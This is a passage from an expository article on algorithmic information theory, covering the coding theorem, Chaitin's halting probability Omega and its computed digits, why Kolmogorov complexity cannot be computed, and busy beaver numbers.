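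The short program can be extremely slow, because F has to repeat the dovetailing until the 513th program halts. This form of the theorem places no limit on running time, and versions for programs with limited time need separate arguments. An observer also cannot tell which request for x will be the last, because another program for x may still halt and lead to a shorter codeword.

### What the theorem implies about programs

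By the theorem, the shortest program for x contributes at least a fixed fraction, 2^(-c), of the total probability m(x). So no string has more than 2^c programs of the shortest length, since their combined probability would exceed m(x).

Gács also counts the longer programs for x. Up to a constant factor, the number of n-bit programs is 2^(n − K(x,n)), where K(x,n) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and the number n. The probability that U, fed with coin tosses, prints x after reading exactly n bits is the number of n-bit programs for x times 2^(-n). It is also the probability of producing the pair (x, n) on a machine that prints the length of its program along with the output, so it is at most a constant factor times m(x,n). Gács proves the lower bound by building long programs out of a short one for the pair.

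Given an output x, the probability that any single program k bits longer than the shortest produced it is about 2^(-k), up to a constant factor. Ruffini gives the same figure as a bound on the probability that the program was k bits longer at all, which goes too far because there may be very many programs of that length. Take a program that starts with a fixed prefix s, gives the number 1,000 in 19 self-delimiting bits, continues with the shortest program for x, and then reads and discards 1,000 more bits before it prints x. The discarded bits can take any values, so there are 2^1000 such programs. Their combined weight is 2^(-(K(x) + 19 + |s|)), which is at least a share of 2^(-(19 + |s| + c)) of m(x). Ruffini's bound would put the share below 2^(-1000), up to a constant factor. In general, specifying the number n of discarded bits takes only about 2 log n bits, so the probability that the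 program has n extra bits need not fall faster than about 1/n².

The theorem also lets us prove facts about shortest programs by working with probabilities. Chaitin's result that at most a fraction of about 2^(-k) of the strings of length n have K(x) below n + K(n) − k can be proved this way. The sum of m(x) over all strings of length n defines a weighting of the numbers n that can be approximated from below, so it is at most a constant times m(n). The average of m(x) over these 2^n strings is therefore at most a constant times 2^(-n) · m(n), and at most a fraction 2^(-k) of the strings can exceed the average by a factor of 2^k. The coding theorem converts this bound on probabilities into Chaitin's bound on program lengths.

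The coding theorem also links Kolmogorov complexity to Shannon's entropy. For any known distribution w, a classical construction gives a prefix-free code that encodes x in at most −log w(x) + 1 bits, but the decoder must be built for w. Gács describes the reference machine U as a universal code, because it decodes for all distributions that are approximable from below, with a loss that depends on w and not on x. In the earlier example of 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the process has a 100-bit description and an entropy of 4,690 bits. The shortest programs form a prefix-free code, and no such code can have an average length below the entropy, so their average length is at least 4,690 bits. By dominance and the coding theorem, it is at most about 4,790 bits plus a constant.

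### Frequency as a measure of complexity

The theorem lets us get from frequencies to complexities without looking for a shortest program. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) rewrites it as K(s) = −log m(s) + O(1), where O(1) is the constant, and infers that we can calculate a string's complexity from how often it appears. Two conditions limit this use.

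One limitation is the constant c. The estimate −log m(x) is never higher than K(x), but it can be up to c bits lower. If x is more than 2^c times as frequent as y, then x has the lower complexity, but for smaller ratios the theorem does not determine which is simpler. On the toy machine of the previous section, two equally frequent outputs had complexities of 2 and 3. An error of 100 bits hardly matters for strings of a million bits, but for strings of 12 bits it is larger than any difference we might want to measure. The choice of universal machine can also make c arbitrarily large. If we modify U so that an initial 0 makes it read and discard 1,000 bits and print "0", while 1,001 initial 1s make it behave as before, the new machine is still universal, but on it −log m("0") is at most 1 and K("0") is 1,001.

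The other condition concerns the machine that produces the frequencies. If we observe the outputs of a machine T that is not universal, the proof still applies, with T's output probabilities in place of m. It shows that frequent outputs of T have short programs on U, with a constant that depends on T. They may not have short programs on T itself, as the machine that ignores 1,000 of its 1,001 input bits shows. An unusually frequent output is therefore evidence of a short description in a general programming language, not of a short input to the system that produced it. Some simple strings may also not be frequent on T, because T may be unable to produce them.

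The coding theorem has a counterpart for sets of strings, with many improbable strings in place of many long programs. According to *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (2022), earlier work showed that the total of m(x) over a "non-exotic" set is close to m of its most probable member. An exotic set is, roughly, one that carries a lot of information about which programs halt. If we pick about a million strings of 1,000 bits at random, their total probability is about 2^20 times that of a typical one. Since about one string in 2^20 has a program 20 bits shorter than usual, the set is likely to contain one. To build a set of the same size without such a string, one has to exclude the simple strings deliberately, which requires knowing which short programs halt.

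Banerjee replaces programs that print x with programs that rearrange the set of all strings, leaving only x where it was, and finds that the resulting probabilities agree with m up to a constant factor. Banerjee says this restates a theorem of Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré.

### Why the theorem fails for growing sequences

M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x. The corresponding complexity is the monotone complexity Km(x), the length of the shortest program that makes the machine's output begin with x. This program contributes 2^(-Km(x)) to M(x), so −log M(x) ≤ Km(x). Levin conjectured that −log M(x) and Km(x) agree up to a constant, as −log m(x) and K(x) do. Gács (1983) disproved the conjecture in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* by analysing a game about computer memory.

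The game has two players, User and Server. User requests memory for various items and can increase a request at any time. Server allocates memory permanently and must give each item some of its memory in one piece. In the proof of the coding theorem, the memory is the interval from 0 to 1, the items are strings, and the size of a piece determines the length of a codeword. The items are independent in this case, and Server can satisfy every request up to a constant factor by waiting for it to double before allocating more.

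For M the items form a tree, because every output that begins with 10 also begins with 1. The request for x must be at least as large as the requests for x0 and x1 together. x0 and x1 must get non-overlapping memory within that of x, and x needs a single piece in proportion to its own request. User can exploit this by taking a large number of strings x, none of which begins another, and requesting memory of size e/2 for each x0. For each x0, Server can then either keep the neighbouring piece of size e/2 free in case x needs it later, or use it for some other string.

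If Server keeps the piece next to x0 free, User requests nothing more under that x, and Server has reserved e for a request of e/2. If Server gives that piece away, User requests another e/2 for x1. The request for x is now e, and since the piece next to x0 is no longer available, Server has to find a new piece of size e. It has then used 3e/2 for a request of e. Either way, Server uses at least 1.5 times what User requested. By nesting this strategy inside itself on a taller tree, User can force a factor of 2, and on still taller trees, any factor.

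This refutes the conjecture because the universal monotone machine is a Server. Whenever a program p makes the output begin with x, the machine in effect allocates p's stretch of the line to x. User's strategy is computable, so its requests define a semimeasure that M dominates. For any factor User can force, some string x has an M(x) that exceeds the weight of its shortest program by about that factor. The gap between Km(x) and −log M(x) is therefore unbounded.

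The trees have to be very tall, so the gap grows slowly. In Gács's proof, the gap exceeds the inverse Ackermann function of the length of x for infinitely many lengths. That function is at most 4 for any length that could occur in practice. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) strengthened the result, and *Randomness and Computability* (Day, 2021) gives the improved bound as log log n for strings of length n. To force a gap of c bits, User needs strings whose length grows roughly like 2^(c · 2^c), and solving for c gives about log log n.

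The gap between Km(x) and −log M(x) also has an upper bound. A program given a number a can search for strings x with M(x) > 2^(-a). Fewer than 2^a of these can lie on separate branches of the tree, so the program can assign each branch an a-bit code when the branch appears, and extend the output for that code as the branch grows. Specifying a takes extra bits, at most on the order of log n. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a bound of this form, in which Km(x) exceeds −log M(x) by at most the complexity of the number −log M(x), plus a constant.

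For a string of a million bits, log log n is about 4.3, while stating a takes up to about 29 bits. The failure therefore never exceeds a tiny fraction of a long string's length. It also disappears on any computable list of strings in which none is the beginning of another. On such a list, the values of M behave like those of an ordinary semimeasure, and K(x), Km(x) and −log M(x) all agree up to a constant.

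## Chaitin's Omega: the probability that a random program halts

The sum of m(x) over all strings x is the probability that U halts at all, whatever it prints. Each halting program has exactly one output, so we can also take the sum program by program:

Ω = Σ 2^(-|p|), summed over all programs p on which U halts.

Chaitin introduced this number, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, in his 1975 paper. Every prefix-free machine has a halting probability, including the toy machine, where it is 3/4, but only the halting probabilities of universal machines are called Omega numbers. Since there are many universal machines, *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2018) treats Ω as a family of numbers rather than a single constant like π.

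In binary, Ω is a 0, a point and then an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. These digits encode the answers to the halting problem, and no program can shorten them by more than a constant.

### Settling halting questions with the digits

Suppose we have the first n digits of Ω, and let Ω_n be the fraction they form. The later digits add less than 2^(-n), so

Ω_n ≤ Ω < Ω_n + 2^(-n).

Now we run all programs by dovetailing, add 2^(-|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts, and stop as soon as the total reaches Ω_n. If another program of at most n bits halted later, it would add at least 2^(-n), bringing the total to at least Ω_n + 2^(-n), which is more than Ω. The total can never exceed Ω, so any program of at most n bits that is still running when we stop will never halt.

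The total is certain to reach Ω_n because Ω has infinitely many 1s in its binary expansion and is therefore larger than Ω_n. If Ω were a finite binary fraction, a program could contain its exact value and, for every n, wait until the total came within 2^(-n) of it. The program would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

On the toy machine, Ω = 3/4, and its first three digits are 110. The total reaches 3/4 at stage 5,000, when the input 0111 halts. The inputs 110 and 111 are still running. If either halted, it would add 1/8 and raise the total to 7/8, but the three digits put Ω below 7/8, so neither ever halts. Two digits would not be enough, because 0.11 only puts Ω between 3/4 and 1, so one of the two inputs could still halt.

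Many open problems amount to halting questions. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test the even numbers in turn and halt at the first exception, so the conjecture is true exactly if this program never halts. *What Is . . . a Halting Probability?* (Calude and Chaitin, 2010) reported that 7,780 digits of Omega for one particular universal machine would be enough to decide the Riemann hypothesis, then an open conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

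The digits of Omega would be no practical help, because the time needed to extract the answers from them grows faster than any computable function of n (Calude, Dinneen and Shu, 2002, *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*). If a computable function bounded that time, we could run every program for that long and would not need the digits.

### A table of answers is much longer

A table can record which programs halt, with one entry for each string of at most n bits, 1 if U halts after reading exactly that string and 0 otherwise. Counting the empty string, the table has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1 entries. The first n digits of Ω determine all of them. For the toy machine and n = 3, three digits determine 15 entries, which are 1 for 00, 010, 100 and 101 and 0 for the rest. For n = 84, 84 digits determine about 4 · 10^25 entries.

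Calude and Chaitin explain that the table is wasteful because we can recover it from just the number of listed programs that halt. We run them all until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. The count takes at most n + 1 bits. On the toy machine the count for n = 3 is four, and the fourth program halts at stage 9, so we get the answers much sooner than we would from Ω. But this count doesn't help with longer programs. To settle the 4-bit inputs we need a new count, which is six. The digits of Ω work for all lengths at once, since each new digit extends the ones before it. A list of the separate counts for every length up to n would take about n²/2 bits.

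Getting the digits of Ω from the table is less direct. Adding up the weights of all halting programs in the table is not enough, because the longer programs missing from the table weigh too much. Barmpalias cites a result of the logician Robert Solovay that U has about 2^(n − K(n)) halting programs of exactly n bits, up to a constant factor. Their combined weight is therefore about 2^(-K(n)), which shrinks far more slowly than 2^(-n), since K(n) is only of the order of log n.

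The table does determine the digits if we look up the right programs. For any fraction q, there is a program that dovetails all the others, adds up the probabilities of those that halt, and halts when the total exceeds q. It halts exactly if Ω is greater than q. We look up this program for q = 1/2, then for 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, finding one digit of Ω with each step. A program containing an n-digit q may need n + K(n) bits, plus a constant, so the table must include programs of that length. Barmpalias gives the same length.

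### Why the digits cannot be compressed

Let w be the string formed by the first n digits of Ω. There is a constant c, which depends on U but not on n, such that

K(w) > n − c.

To prove this, we build a machine G that turns any description of w into a string that no short program can produce. G first runs U on its input until U halts with some output w. It treats w as the first |w| digits of Ω and dovetails all programs until the total weight of those that have halted reaches 0.w. It then collects the outputs of the halted programs of at most |w| bits and prints the first string, in order of length, that is not among them.

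If w consists of the first n digits of Ω, no other program of at most n bits will ever halt. The string z that G prints is therefore not the output of any program of at most n bits, so K(z) > n. But G can produce z from the shortest program for w, which has K(w) bits. If r is the prefix that makes U imitate G, then K(z) ≤ |r| + K(w). Together, the two inequalities give K(w) > n − |r|, so we can take c = |r|.

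The proof needs a universal machine because U must be able to simulate G. The toy machine's halting probability is 0.11000..., and a short program prints as many of its digits as we like.

So no program can compute Ω. If a program could print the first n digits for any given n, their complexity would be at most K(n) plus a constant. For a million digits, this upper bound is about 29 bits plus a constant, while the theorem's lower bound is a million bits minus a constant. For large enough n, the two bounds contradict each other.

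Calude and Chaitin state that no algorithm can compute more than finitely many digits of Ω, even scattered ones. This follows from the inequality above. Suppose a program could find infinitely many digits together with their positions. We could then describe the start of Ω by giving the number 1,000 in 19 self-delimiting bits, using the program to find 1,000 digits, and supplying only the others up to the last position it found. This saves 981 bits, less a constant for the instructions. For a million digits the saving is nearly a million bits, so it eventually exceeds any constant, which contradicts the inequality. The result still allows some digits to be found, and mathematicians have found some for particular machines.

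A real number between 0 and 1 is algorithmically random if there is a constant c such that the first n digits have complexity above n − c for every n. This definition is equivalent to an older one by the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, which requires the number to pass every statistical test that a program can carry out. For example, in any base, all blocks of k digits appear equally often in Ω. A number whose digits come from coin tosses is random with probability 1, but mathematicians had few definite examples of random numbers before Ω. According to Barmpalias, the most concrete was a number that Zvonkin and Levin described in 1970, whose definition is logically more complicated than that of a halting probability.

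Ω is nevertheless less random than a typical sequence of coin tosses. The first n digits of any sequence have complexity at most n + K(n), up to a constant. In a sequence of coin tosses, with probability 1, there are infinitely many n for which the complexity of the first n digits is within a constant of this maximum. For Ω, the gap between the complexity and the maximum grows without bound. Barmpalias reports a remark by Denis Hirschfeldt that numbers like Ω contain enough information to "fake" randomness. By this he means that Ω passes all of Martin-Löf's tests even though its digits can be used to solve the halting problem, while a slightly stricter definition of randomness excludes every number with that property.

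The answers to the halting problem are spread over whole runs of Ω's digits. Someone who had only every second digit could not solve the halting problem, and therefore could not compute the missing digits.

### Which numbers are Omega numbers

A real number is approximable from below if a program can list increasing fractions that converge to it. Every Omega number is random, and it is approximable from below because dovetailing produces such fractions. Conversely, every random number strictly between 0 and 1 that is approximable from below is the halting probability of some universal prefix-free machine.

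The proof took about 25 years. *Differences of halting probabilities* (Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye, 2018) traces it to an unpublished manuscript that Solovay wrote in 1975. Solovay ranked the numbers that are approximable from below by how hard they are to approximate, and showed that Omega numbers are at the top of the ranking. In 2001, Calude, Hertling, Khoussainov and Wang proved that any number ranked at least as high as a random one is random. That year, Kučera and Slaman proved that every random number in the ranking is at the top.

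Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, show in a footnote how to get from a place at the top to a machine. Let β be a random number between 0 and 1 that is approximable from below. Because β is at the top of the ranking, we can write

β = 2^(-k) · Ω + α

for some whole number k and some α that is also approximable from below. This is the step that requires randomness. The difference between two numbers approximable from below is often not approximable from below itself, because both numbers keep rising.

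We now build a machine V with halting probability β. If its input begins with k zeros, V ignores them and behaves like U on the rest, which contributes 2^(-k) · Ω to the halting probability. V uses the inputs that don't begin with k zeros for α. Each time the lower bound on α rises, V reserves new codewords among these inputs whose weights add up to the rise, as in the proof of the coding theorem, and halts on all of them. There is room for all the codewords if k is large enough. They contribute α in total, so V halts with probability 2^(-k) · Ω + α = β. V is universal because it can run any program for U with k zeros added in front.

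If we only want to choose the first few digits, a simpler machine is enough. Let D be the binary number formed by any k digits we choose. The machine reads k bits. It halts if they form a number smaller than D, continues as U does if they form D, and runs forever if they form a larger number. With D = 11, for example, it halts on 00, 01 and 10 and becomes U after 11, so its halting probability is 3/4 + Ω/4. In general, the binary expansion of its halting probability consists of the k chosen digits followed by the digits of Ω.

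We can design a machine whose Omega number begins with ten 1s, so that it halts with probability above 0.999, or with ten 0s, so that it halts with probability below 0.001. We can also make the number begin with the first thousand binary digits of the fractional part of π. So "the probability that a random program halts" has no typical value, and the first digits of any one Omega number reflect the design of its machine. Still, different Omega numbers contain nearly the same information. Barmpalias reports that about n + 2 log n digits of one are enough to compute the first n digits of any other, and that n + log n are not always enough. For a million digits, about 40 extra digits are enough.

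The characterisation can be used to recognise other Omega numbers. For any single string x, the value m(x) is an Omega number because it can be approximated from below and, on a universal machine, is random. More generally, Chaitin observed that if a program can list the members of a nonempty set of strings, then the probability that U prints a member of the set is an Omega number. One such set consists of all theorems that follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

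Barmpalias and Lewis-Pye proved the same for sets whose non-members a program can list, such as the statements that are not theorems of arithmetic. This is more surprising, because a statement we have counted as a non-theorem may turn out much later to be a theorem. We would then have to subtract the programs that print it, so our estimate of the probability of printing a non-theorem could go down as well as up. This probability is the probability of halting minus the probability of printing a theorem. Both are Omega numbers, and the difference between two Omega numbers is not always random (it is 0 if they are equal), but this one is always random and approximable from below.

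### The digits that people have computed

Lower bounds on Ω are easy to find, but its digits are harder to determine because a program that halts later can change many of them at once. At stage 20 the toy machine's total is 11/16, or 0.1011 in binary. At stage 5,000 the program 0111 adds 1/16, which brings the total to 0.1100 and changes three of the four digits. A digit is certain only when a lower bound and an upper bound agree on it and on all the digits before it.

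Calude, Dinneen and Shu were the first to prove some digits this way. They used a small programming language that Chaitin had designed, in which a program is a row of instructions followed by its data. Each character takes 7 bits, so program lengths are multiples of 7 bits. They ran every candidate of up to 84 bits for up to 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never halt. The number of halting programs rose from 1 at 7 bits to 2,559,837 at 84 bits.

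This settled the halting problem for all programs of up to 84 bits, but it did not give 84 digits. Longer programs also add to the total, and enough of them could change an early digit. To limit their effect, the team counted the 84-bit strings that could still be the beginning of a longer program. There were about 403 million without the halt instruction and 1.7 million with it. Even if all permitted continuations halted, they would together add less than 2^(-68). An addition of that size can still carry over from the 68th digit to the 65th, which leaves 64 certain digits:

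```
0000001000000100000110001000011010001111110010111011101000010000
```

Whether these are digits of an Omega number depends on what "universal" means. Chaitin pointed out an error in the preliminary version that the team published in 2000. The machine in that version, like Bédard's machine that reads programs as runs of 1s, could imitate every other prefix-free machine, but not by adding a fixed prefix to that machine's programs. The incompressibility proof needs such a prefix. Without it, the halting probability can still be approximated from below, but it need not be random.

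For the published version, the team changed the machine and described the new one as universal in the stronger sense. *Binary expansion of a Chaitin Omega number Omega_U* (Sloane, 2003) lists the digits in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. In 2009 the computer scientist John Tromp commented on that entry that the new machine is not universal either. The program's data consist of 0s and 1s, but each is a character that takes up 7 bits, so the new machine needs 7,000 bits plus a constant to imitate a machine on a 1,000-bit program.

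Tromp's objection is correct, since the paper counts data at 7 bits per character. MathWorld's *Chaitin's Constant* now gives the same reason for treating the number separately from the Omega numbers. *Decimal expansion of a non-random Chaitin's constant* (Weisstein, 2004) gives its value as 0.00787499... . The number is still uncomputable. If we repeat the incompressibility proof for this machine, the program for z has 7 · K(w) bits plus a constant, so the first n digits have complexity of at least about n/7.

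In 2007, Calude and Dinneen, in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers*, obtained digits of two numbers that do qualify. They reduced the language to 16 characters of 4 bits each and let programs read their data in one of two ways, either one raw bit at a time or four bits at a time. Either way, each bit of data adds only one bit to the length of the program, so imitation has a fixed cost. They proved 40 digits for the version that reads single bits and 43 for the other:

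```
0001000000010000101001110111000011111010
0001000000010000101001110111000100000101110
```

The first 31 digits of the two numbers are the same. Both numbers are about 0.0628, and nearly all of that comes from the shortest possible program, a single halt instruction one character long, which contributes 1/16, or 0.0625.

For the upper bound, Calude and Dinneen used an argument suggested by Tromp. Suppose the machine has read k bits and tries to read another. By Kraft's inequality, the halting programs that begin with these k bits have a total weight of at most 2^(-k). So Ω is at most the lower bound plus the total weight of all unfinished inputs. On the toy machine at stage 20, the unfinished inputs 0111, 110 and 111 have a total weight of 5/16, so Ω is between 11/16 and 1. If we can prove that 110 and 111 run forever, the upper bound falls to 3/4.

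These proofs of non-halting are the weak point of the method. Calude and Dinneen first discarded programs with obvious loops and then ran the others for up to 1,000 jumps. They examined the programs that were still running, partly by hand, and acknowledged that mistakes were possible among the longest. As a check, they assumed that 5 percent of the longest programs they had classed as non-halting do halt, and the 43 digits stayed the same. This makes an error in the digits unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than a proof for each program.

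More computing gives few additional digits of Omega. For the version that reads single bits, Calude and Dinneen examined programs of more than 80 bits, but the data up to 60 bits would have given the same 40 digits. Calude and colleagues had called the earlier procedure "essentially non-scalable" because every further step requires proofs that particular programs never halt, and no general method can supply them. Any fixed set of sound axioms can establish only finitely many digits.

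### The objection that Omega is not a probability

Chaitin has described Ω as the chance of getting a program that halts if we put all possible programs in a bag, shake it and pick one. In a part of *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) written with Manizheh Jalilvand and Behzad Nikzad, Salehi argues that no such probability exists. A probability needs a set of possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. The finite strings are the natural set, but their weights 2^(-length) add up to infinity, since the strings of each length have a total weight of 1.

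We could first pick a length at random and then toss a coin for each bit. Salehi proves that the probability of getting a halting program this way is always less than Ω, whatever probabilities we give the lengths. On the toy machine, halting programs make up 1/4 of the 2-bit strings, 3/8 of the 3-bit strings and 1/8 of the 4-bit strings. The probability of halting is then a weighted average of these fractions (and of 0 for the other lengths), so it is at most 3/8, while Ω is their sum, 3/4. The same reasoning applies to any machine that has halting programs of at least two lengths, because a weighted average of several positive fractions is less than their sum.

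The set of possible outcomes that Salehi asks for is the set of infinite sequences of coin tosses, which has a standard probability measure. Chaitin's program tape, which is filled in advance, holds one such sequence. Ω is the probability that the sequence begins with a halting program. Salehi quotes this definition from a 2021 paper by Bienvenu, Csima and Harrison-Trainor, and Calude and colleagues had defined the probability in the same way in 2002.

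Salehi (2025), in *A Bit of a Note on Halting Probabilities*, calls this a mathematically proven fact and adds a version without infinite sequences, which uses the probability that the results of N coin tosses begin with a halting program. On the toy machine, this probability is 1/4 for two tosses, 5/8 for three and 3/4 for four or more. On any machine, it rises towards Ω as N grows.

The objection is right about the bag but does not affect the mathematics. We define Ω by letting the machine ask for a toss whenever it needs one, so nobody picks the number of tosses beforehand. The objection does affect how we read the numbers. A value of 0.0628 for one of the 2007 machines means that about 6 percent of all toss sequences begin with a program that halts, not that about 6 percent of the machine's programs halt. Many of the other sequences fail because they do not begin with a valid program.

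Salehi also proposes other halting probabilities. One comes from numbering the finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, giving string n a probability of 2^(-n), and adding up the probabilities of the halting programs. This is a true probability over finite strings, and Salehi expects it to have most of the properties of Ω, but it lacks the most important one, randomness. Its nth binary digit is 1 exactly if string n is a halting program, so its digits are the entries of the halting table. This makes it uncomputable, but it is far from random, because its first 2^n digits can be computed from the number of halting programs among the first 2^n strings, which takes only about n bits to write down.

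Another proposal is to divide Ω by the total weight of all valid programs, whether they halt or not. This gives the probability that a sequence of tosses begins with a halting program, given that it begins with a valid one. Salehi takes the total weight of the valid programs to be a computable number. If it is, the quotient is still random and can still be approximated from below, and it is the Omega number of some other universal machine.

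## Why complexity and algorithmic probability cannot be computed

The obvious way to find K(x), trying every program in order of length, fails because of the halting problem, but that alone does not rule out a cleverer method. Kolmogorov remarked in 1965 that no method exists, but gave no proof. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, suggests that the first written proof may be the one in Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey.

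### A short program for a complex string

Suppose some program computes K. We can then write another program that takes a number n, goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first string x with K(x) > n. This program always halts, because fewer than 2^(n+1) programs have n bits or fewer, so only finitely many strings have complexity n or less.

But the search is itself a program for x. It consists of the number n, which takes at most 2 log n + 1 bits in the self-delimiting code used earlier, and s bits of fixed instructions, which include the supposed program for K. Therefore

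n < K(x) ≤ 2 log n + 1 + s.

No program can compute K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. If one could, another program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first x with K(x) > n. That program would consist of s bits of fixed code plus the bits needed to write n, so K(x) would be at most the sum of the two. If s is 5,000 and n is 10,000, which takes 27 bits to write in a self-delimiting code, then K(x) would be both above 10,000 and at most 5,027, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any s when n is large enough, because the number of bits needed to write n grows only logarithmically.

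Gács compares the argument to Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words". The phrase seems to define that number in 12 words. The paradox arises because "defined" is vague. "Printed by a program of at most n bits" is precise, so the assumption that K has a program must be false. For every n, there is a first string with complexity above n, but no program can find it for every n.

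A program that may run forever on some inputs, but outputs the correct value of K whenever it halts, can halt on only finitely many strings, such as those in a built-in table. Suppose it halted on infinitely many. We could then run it on all strings by dovetailing and print the first string for which it outputs a value above n. Only finitely many strings have complexity n or less, so the search would end, and we would get the same contradiction.

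The condition that the program is never wrong is essential. For every length n, at least one string has plain complexity C(x) of n or more, and none has more than n + c, for some constant c. So there is some d between 0 and c such that C(x) = |x| + d for infinitely many strings. A program that always answers |x| + d is right infinitely often, but it is also wrong infinitely often, and no algorithm can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

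### No useful lower bounds

The contradiction requires only that the reported value never exceed K(x), so the argument also applies to lower bounds. If a program returned arbitrarily large lower bounds on K, we could search for the first string with a bound above n and reach the same contradiction. Every computable lower bound on K therefore has a ceiling. For plain complexity, Gács shows that the bounds from an l-bit program stay below l + 2 log l, up to a constant. So a one-megabyte program could not prove, for any file however large, that its shortest description is much longer than a megabyte.

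The standard proof also rules out every approximation with a bounded error, as Bauwens and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. If a program always came within 100 bits of K(x), subtracting 100 from its answers would give an unbounded computable lower bound on K(x), which cannot exist. Approximations that are always correct to within a factor of 2 are impossible too, since halving them would also give such a bound.

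A program also cannot list infinitely many strings that all satisfy K(x) ≥ |x|/2, because |x|/2 would then be an unbounded computable lower bound on K for the listed strings. *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (2014) calls it well known that a program can list only finitely many strings of high complexity.

### The same argument for algorithmic probability

The proof that m cannot be computed does not need the coding theorem. Suppose a program computes m(x) to any accuracy. Given n, we go through the strings until we find an x for which m(x) is certain to be below 2^(-n). One exists because there are infinitely many strings and their values of m add up to at most 1. This search is a program for x with at most 2 log n + 1 + s bits, and every program for x with L bits adds 2^(-L) to m(x). With s = 5,000 and n = 10,000 as before, m(x) would be both below 2^(-10000) and at least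 2^(-5027), which is impossible.

The search works just as well with any computable upper bound on m, so every such bound stays above some positive constant. It also works for M, the probability that the output begins with x. The values of M over the 2^n strings of length n sum to at most 1, so at least one of these strings has M(x) ≤ 2^(-n), and a program that computed M could find a string with a value almost that low. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* proves that M, like m, is approximable from below but not computable.

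### Bounds that improve from one side

We can approximate K from above. We start with the length of a program that contains x and prints it, run all programs by dovetailing, and replace the estimate whenever a shorter program prints x. The estimate never rises, and it eventually settles at K(x). No general test can detect when this has happened, because applying it after every stage would let us compute K, which is impossible. Vitányi adds that for any fixed number of stages and any error bound, the estimates for infinitely many strings are off by more than that bound.

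The bound on m(x) rises, whereas the estimate of K(x) falls, but a lower bound on m(x) is also an upper bound on −log m(x). Unlike the estimate of K(x), the bound on m(x) never reaches its final value, because x has infinitely many programs and at every stage some have not yet been counted. K cannot also be approximated from below, because we could then compute K(x) by running both approximations until they were less than 1 apart.

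Plain complexity has many good upper bounds. Levin proved that a function F approximable from above is an upper bound on plain complexity, up to a constant, exactly if, for every k, at most about 2^k strings x have F(x) < k (the theorem is in Gács's lecture notes). The length of a compressed file meets this condition, because only 2^k − 1 files have fewer than k bits. We can also try several compressors and keep the shortest result, since a few bits are enough to record which compressor we used.

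Such a bound may still be far too high, and judging its error requires some assumption about where the string came from. Vitányi describes a 2014 method by Bloem and others that assumes the data come from a restricted class of sources. It gives a computable estimate whose probability of being off by more than k bits falls exponentially as k grows. According to Vitányi, Bloem and others did not provide concrete classes of sources for practical use.

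### Halting, K, m and Omega determine one another

Anyone who could answer every halting question could compute K, m and Ω. They would discard the programs that never halt, run the others in order of length, and stop at the first that prints x, whose length is K(x). The method that finds the digits of Ω from a table of halting programs also gives m(x) when applied to the running total for x alone. Conversely, as we have seen, anyone who knew the digits of Ω could answer every halting question.

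The value of m for a single string is also enough to decide whether any given program halts. Let s be a prefix that makes U run the rest of its input as a program and, if that program halts, print "0". Then p halts exactly if sp prints "0". We can decide whether it does from the first |s| + |p| digits of m("0"). The method is the same as for deciding whether a program halts from the digits of Ω, except that we count only the programs that print "0".

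Solving the halting problem from K is harder, because K(x) is only a length and has no obvious connection with running times. Chaitin, Arslanov and Calude (1995), in *Program-Size Complexity Computes the Halting Problem*, give two proofs. Chaitin's proof starts by noting that an n-bit program that halts after t steps describes the number t, since U can run the program and count the steps. So K(t) ≤ n + c for some constant c. If we can find a time T such that every number from T onwards has complexity above n + c, any n-bit program still running at time T will run forever.

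To find T, we choose a length k and dovetail until the estimates for all k-bit strings have come down to their true complexities. We can recognise this moment because we are assuming that we can compute K. Let T be the stage at which it happens. Anyone who knows k and any number t ≥ T can repeat the dovetailing for t stages, read off the true complexities, and print a k-bit string with the highest one, which is k + K(k) up to a constant. The description of this string consists of descriptions of t and k, so

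k + K(k) ≤ K(t) + K(k) + a constant.

Hence K(t) is at least k minus a constant for every t ≥ T. If we choose k larger than n by a large enough fixed amount, every such t has complexity above n + c, as required.

### The busy beaver function

Calude (2013), in *The Halting Problem*, uses a similar idea to prove Turing's theorem without constructing a machine that halts only if it doesn't halt. Suppose some program could decide halting. For a given N, we could discard all programs of up to N bits that never halt, run the rest, and print one more than the largest number any of them prints. For large N, this procedure can itself be written as a program of fewer than N bits. It would then be one of the programs it runs, so its output would have to be larger than itself.

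Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, defines B(n) as the largest number with plain complexity at most n. Up to a constant shift in n, this is also the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) shows that listing all strings of complexity at most n takes about B(n) steps, again up to a constant shift in n. B grows too fast for any computable function to bound it from above, because running each program for the number of steps given by such a bound would solve the halting problem.

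The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the original version in 1962. It measures a machine's size by its number of states, which are the rows of its rule table. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s.

| States | Longest run of a machine that halts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
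| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | unknown, more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

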